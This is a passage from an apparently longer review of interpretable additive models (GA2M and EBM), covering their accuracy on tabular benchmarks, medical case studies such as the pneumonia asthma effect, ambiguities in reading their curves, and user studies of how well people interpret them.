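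*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard that compares these models with older methods and with EBMs, the present-day form of GA2M. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues screened 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, including the concrete data. They required a real prediction task, between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and rows that could reasonably be split at random. For most of the older methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. A "tuned" entry uses the settings that did best in cross-validation within the training data, and a "tuned and ensembled" entry takes a weighted average of the predictions of several versions. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try for EBMs.

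The main score is an Elo rating, as in chess. Two models meet on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings are set so that

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A random forest with default settings is set at 1,000 points. Elo ignores the margin of victory, so a win in the fourth decimal place counts as much as a large one.

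The leaderboard therefore has a second column, which Erickson and colleagues call improvability. It shows the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to equal the best model's on each dataset, averaged over datasets. The error is RMSE for regression, log loss (a penalty on poor probabilities) for outcomes with more than two classes, and 1 − AUC for yes/no outcomes. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the best model has an AUC of 0.96, the error of a model with an AUC of 0.95 would have to fall by 20%, from 0.05 to 0.04, so large percentages can correspond to small differences in AUC.

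*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026. The table below uses tuned and ensembled entries, except for Kumo-Tabular, the highest-rated foundation model overall, which ran with default settings.

| Model | Elo, all 51 | Error gap, all 51 | Elo, classification (38) | Error gap, classification | Elo, regression (13) | Error gap, regression |
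|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 33.8% | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 1,185 | 25.0% | 1,183 | 15.9% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 17.8% | 1,365 | 20.1% | 1,444 | 11.1% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |

The 2013 result has held up against random forests, but not against stronger models. The EBM's rating is 81 points higher than the random forest's, which means it should win on about 61% of datasets, though the error bars of the two ratings just overlap. XGBoost and LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, should beat the EBM on about 65% and 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. LightGBM's error gap to the best is 17.1%, which is 3.5 percentage points smaller than the EBM's, so the two share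 most of that gap.

That distance has grown since 2025. At TabArena's launch, the EBM's error gap was 14.4% and LightGBM's was 8.3%. RealMLP, a neural network, led with a gap of 6.4%, which had risen to 15.1% by October 2026. The gaps grew because newer foundation models lowered the best error. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a version of LimiX-2, another foundation model, led a field of 109 entries in November, 27 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

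On classification, the EBM is rated well above random forests and only 63 points below XGBoost. On regression, it is slightly below random forests and almost 300 points below XGBoost. The regression ratings are imprecise because there are only 13 datasets, and the EBM's error bar extends 190 points downward, so its order relative to random forests is uncertain. Its deficit against boosted trees is too large for this imprecision to explain. A possible reason is that the regression datasets contain far more structure that simple models miss, since linear models are within 120 points of random forests on classification but about 750 points behind on regression.

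The "EBM" in these comparisons is also harder to read than a single EBM because it combines several. In regression, the weighted average is still a sum of curves and surfaces, though it may contain more feature pairs than any one of the models. In classification, averaging the models' probabilities would not give an exact sum on the log-odds scale. The tuned EBM without ensembling has a rating of 1,220, so a user who wants one exact set of plots gives up a little more accuracy.

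### A screening task on which the models tie

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the leaderboard. They used 442,067 people's answers to a 2022 United States health survey to predict who reported ever having had a heart attack; 5.7% did. They trained ten kinds of model, from logistic regression to two tabular foundation models, and repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data.

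Before training, they decided that an AUC difference of less than 0.005 would not matter. By that standard the EBM was non-inferior to all nine rivals: the data ruled out a shortfall of 0.005 or more. This held for each of the five sets of features they tried. On the main set, with 37 features, the AUCs included:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
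| EBM | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| Random forest | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8395 |

The order is much like a leaderboard's. The EBM loses to CatBoost and TabICL by about 0.001 in AUC, which an Elo rating would count as losses but few people screening patients would care about. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* found similarly small margins elsewhere.

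In that 2026 comparison, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094 over 24 real datasets, and the EBM had 0.9080. XGBoost's average was within 0.0001 of the EBM's.

Elo ignores the size of the margin between models, but that is only part of the explanation. The EBM's error gap relative to the best model is about 0.6% in the screening task but averages 22.1% over TabArena's classification datasets, so the tasks must differ too. Logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model on the survey data, so curves could add little, and interactions even less. A margin of 0.005 is also wider than the range of all ten models, which was 0.0045. The audit shows that the EBM loses nothing important on this task, but the task could not have revealed a weakness in handling complex interactions.

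The choice of features affected AUC far more than the choice of model did. An earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan are often consequences of heart disease, so a screening model should not rely on them. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed these two features, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the range in AUC among the remaining models.

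The models compared with the EBM also differed. On TabArena's classification datasets, TabICL is rated 1,405, the EBM 1,302 and TabPFN v2 1,279, all far below the current leaders. A newer foundation model might do better on the survey data, but ten such different models agreed closely, which suggests that little signal remains to be found.

The 2013 explanation does not account for this tie. With 265,240 training rows, variance should be a minor problem even for a flexible model. The EBM did well because the risk was close to additive, so its restricted form introduced little bias. On a small dataset with many features, it might do equally well because a more flexible model would overfit. A leaderboard average does not show whether either condition holds for a particular dataset, but a user can measure the gap on that dataset by training both kinds of model. At TabArena's launch, the median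 training time with default settings was about five seconds per 1,000 rows for the EBM and two seconds for LightGBM.

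## Whether people can read the models correctly

Giving up accuracy for an additive model makes sense only if people can read the model. In 2013 Lou and colleagues supported the claim that people can do so with one case study, on the web search dataset MSLR10k, and no user test. They plotted the model's ten strongest curves and ten strongest heatmaps, with each term's weight above its plot. Surprisingly, BM25, a formula for how well a page's words match a query, ranked only 70th, though search engineers usually regard it as one of the more powerful features. Inverse document frequency, which measures how rare a word is, had a much higher weight.

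The case study shows that a program can draw and rank the terms, and that the ranking can give an engineer something to investigate, but it doesn't show what the ranking means. BM25 is itself calculated partly from inverse document frequency, so the model may have taken the same information from inverse document frequency instead. Lou and colleagues wrote that experts and feature engineers would find the plots intelligible, but they did not report asking any. The 20 plots showed less than 2% of the model's terms, which consisted of 136 curves and 1,000 heatmaps. Lou and colleagues did not report how much the rest contributed to a typical prediction.

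### The pneumonia and readmission models

The best-known case for GA2M comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate method with readable output learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

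Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Using a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home would deny people with asthma the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern too. They knew several ways to correct the problem with asthma, but they could not tell what else might need correcting, so they chose logistic regression instead.

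In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features and 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. Cross-validation selected 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, so the model had 56 terms. They also fitted a GA2M to a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. This dataset had 3,956 features, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing, and 8.91% of the patients returned. The table gives the AUC of each model on the test data.

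| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

GA2M had the highest AUC on pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The pneumonia margins are small for a test set of 4,352 patients with perhaps 470 deaths. The table has no error bars, and it omits the neural network that the earlier project had rejected. Caruana and colleagues put that network's advantage over logistic regression at about 0.02 on this dataset, which would make it roughly as accurate as GA2M. Still, the readable model seems to have lost little or no accuracy on either task.

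The GA2M learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone looking at the asthma plot could see it. An expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw its plot so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero over the training data, deleting one does not shift the average score. *GAM Changer* (2021) provided an interactive tool for such edits.

The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, a pattern that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered it as 0.

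These examples are good evidence that the plots can expose faults in a model or its data, but weaker evidence that readers will find faults without help, since the researchers already knew about the asthma problem. The problem had also appeared in logistic regression, as a negative coefficient that was just as easy to change. Editing a plot also requires knowledge that the data cannot supply. Deleting the asthma plot removes the false benefit, but people with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not admitted, and the data don't show how far to raise the plot to reflect that.

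The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many to examine one by one, so Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients by showing the six terms that raised each patient's risk most. For one patient, with a predicted probability of 92.64%, all six were drugs, including several for chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7 (Caruana and colleagues write that they triple the odds). But going from the average rate of 8.91% to 92.64% takes an increase of 4.86 in the log-odds. The six terms are a useful clue to why this patient might return, but they account for less than a third of that increase, and the rest comes from terms that the reader does not see.

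### Different curves for the same predictions

A reader who sees every term still needs to know what the height of a curve means, and in a model with pair terms that depends on a convention. In the four-case example, the formula 4x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2 gives exactly the targets 0, 2, 4 and 10. Its curve for x1 rises by 4 and its curve for x2 by 2. The centred GA2M gives the same four predictions, but its curve for x1 rises by 6, from −3 to +3, and its curve for x2 by 4.

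Both versions are correct. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 4 to the prediction when x2 is 0 and 8 when x2 is 1. The curve in the formula shows the effect when x2 is 0, and the centred curve shows the average of the two effects. The predictions don't determine which curve to draw, because any amount added to the curve for x1 can be subtracted from the surface.

The usual remedy is purification, which is based on a statistical method called functional ANOVA. It moves any nonzero average in a surface's rows and columns into the curves, so that every row and column averages zero over the data.

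| Step | Curve for x1 at 0, 1 | Curve for x2 at 0, 1 | Surface at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Move the average for each value of x1 | 0, 6 | 0, 2 | 0, 0, −2, 2 |
| Move the average for each value of x2 | 0, 6 | −1, 3 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| Centre the curves, with an intercept of 4 | −3, 3 | −2, 2 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Each step leaves the predictions unchanged. The result is the centred GA2M, in which the surface contains only what the two curves cannot represent.

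The purified curves still depend on the population. If x2 were 1 in 90% of cases, whatever the value of x1, the curve for x1 would rise by 7.6 instead of 6, even though the model's prediction for each case would be the same. Two hospitals with different patient populations could therefore draw different curves from identical models.

Correlation is a harder problem because purification, which moves effects between a surface and its two curves, doesn't determine how to divide credit between features that carry the same information. If x1 and x2 always had the same value, the data would contain only the targets 0 and 10. A curve for x1 that rises by 10 would fit perfectly, and so would two curves that each rise by 5. If the features are strongly but imperfectly correlated, the division depends on the few cases where they differ. Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing a feature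 and retraining can change the curves of the others.

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) had a practical problem interpreting their model of deaths in intensive care. The model included the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness that adds up three separate scores. It had a curve for the total and one for each score, so a reader had to interpret all four together. Deleting one curve would not remove the effect of consciousness from the model.

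*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared a range of GAM algorithms and found that they can lead to different conclusions about whether the same data show racial bias. An auditor who fits only one might therefore report a pattern that comes from the algorithm rather than the data.

Error bars show part of this uncertainty. Caruana and colleagues drew bars of one standard deviation across 100 rounds of bagging, and used them to dismiss an apparent fall in pneumonia risk above age 100, where there were very few patients. In 2026 Fang and colleagues derived confidence intervals for the curves of their modified EBM without retraining it many times. These intervals show how much a curve might change with another sample from the same population. They do not account for the choice of convention or algorithm, or for a misleading pattern in the population itself. With enough patients,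 the interval around the asthma effect would be very narrow, but acting on the effect would be just as dangerous.

### Tests with doctors and data scientists

Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether doctors could review a GA2M before a hospital used it. Twelve doctors from a German university hospital watched a ten-minute video and then examined four curves and four heatmaps from the intensive-care model. Half of the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

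The doctors read values off the plots correctly 91% of the time. They also judged whether statements about each plot were true, such as "risk is lowest at a breathing rate of about 20". They got 83% of these 360 answers right, where guessing would give 50%. They did about as well on heatmaps as on curves. Their median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, even though they got about one answer in six wrong.

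The doctors also had to decide whether to keep each plot in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues attributed this to different standards, since some doctors kept most plots and would treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge. The disagreement is a problem for the idea that experts can repair a model by editing it, because the repaired model would depend on which expert edited it.

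The test was also easier than a real review. The researchers chose eight plots with relevant medical content from a model with 68, and they had already cut the features from 714 to 34 to make a review feasible. The smaller model had an AUC of 0.850, down from 0.872 and about the same as the 0.848 of a logistic regression on all 714 features. In this case, making the model readable lowered its accuracy, mostly because features were dropped.

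In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues compared how data scientists used two tools, InterpretML's GAM and SHAP, which divides the credit for a black box's prediction among the features. In the first part of the study, they planted common faults in census data about income and watched 11 people work with it using one tool or the other. One fault was to change the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the plot. Only four of the 11 questioned it. One GAM user noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants spotted 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

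Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, 100 using the GAM and 97 using SHAP. The GAM users read the plots more accurately and confidently, and with less mental effort. About half of each group saw explanations altered to show the least important features as the most important. The altered explanations lowered people's confidence in the model, and GAM users were more sceptical of it than SHAP users.

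But the absolute results were poor. Few participants voiced any suspicion, and about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. When asked what the score axis of a single-feature plot represented, only 1.9% of GAM and SHAP users combined gave an accurate description, and 7.5% gave a partly accurate one. People could often find the right point on a curve without knowing what its height measured. The study used a GAM without pairwise terms, so adding heatmaps for them would presumably have made the task harder.

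In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*) asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model, and gave one group no interpretability tool. Those with static plots, from either a GAM or SHAP, spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive versions did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute these results to people settling for the first plausible answer, which a clear plot supplies quickly. The experiment shows that a plot can represent a model exactly and still leave its user worse informed than looking through the data would. Because the result combines GAM and SHAP plots, it does not show how much of the harm came from the GAM.

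### Alternatives to free-form heatmaps

Each question in the doctors' test concerned a single plot, but working out the full effect of a feature in a GA2M often means adding its curve to several heatmaps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a model of hourly bike rentals in which the hour of the day has a curve and seven heatmaps. Even after purification, no single number gives the hour's contribution to a prediction, because each heatmap value belongs to two features jointly.

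The paper proposes a Conditionally Additive Local Model (CALM), which replaces the heatmaps with extra curves that apply under stated conditions. The hour of day has one curve for working days and another for days off. On a working day, moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers CALM's prediction by 353 rentals. In the GA2M, the same change usually lowers it by 257 to 430, depending on the other features.

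In a user study, 25 people answered two questions about the effect of the hour on predicted rentals, first with CALM's curves and then with the GA2M's curve and heatmaps. They got 54% right with CALM and 34% with the GA2M. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert got 65% and 31%, so unfamiliarity with heatmaps probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Most of the overall difference came from the question of how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, which 40% answered correctly with CALM and 12% with the GA2M. On the other question, 68% were correct with CALM and 56% with the GA2M.

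The comparison favoured CALM. Its developers chose the questions, and participants had five practice questions with CALM's plots but none with the GA2M's. Everyone also used CALM first, so the difference in scores may partly reflect practice or fatigue. Two questions about one model are too few for a reliable estimate of the gap. The low score with the GA2M is still a warning, because adding up a curve and several heatmaps by eye is hard whichever model comes first.

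CALM is simpler than an EBM with pairs but often less accurate. The EBM was clearly more accurate on 11 of 24 real datasets, and CALM on only one. On bike rentals, the RMSE was 100.2 for a plain GAM, 62.4 for CALM and 54.8 for the EBM with pairs. So some of the variation that CALM omits for 8 am and 10 am is probably real.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, kept the two-feature plots but restricted their shape. Each surface in a Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) is a single smooth hill or valley that can be stretched and tilted, whereas an EBM's heatmap can have any number of irregular patches. With 15 surfaces, BAM had an RMSE of 66.0 on bike rentals, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for one with pairs. On the other five datasets, it was close to the EBM without pairs, slightly better on one and slightly worse on four. Several surfaces can overlap on the same features, so readers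 may still have to add up plots to find the effect of one feature. Koike did not test BAM with users.
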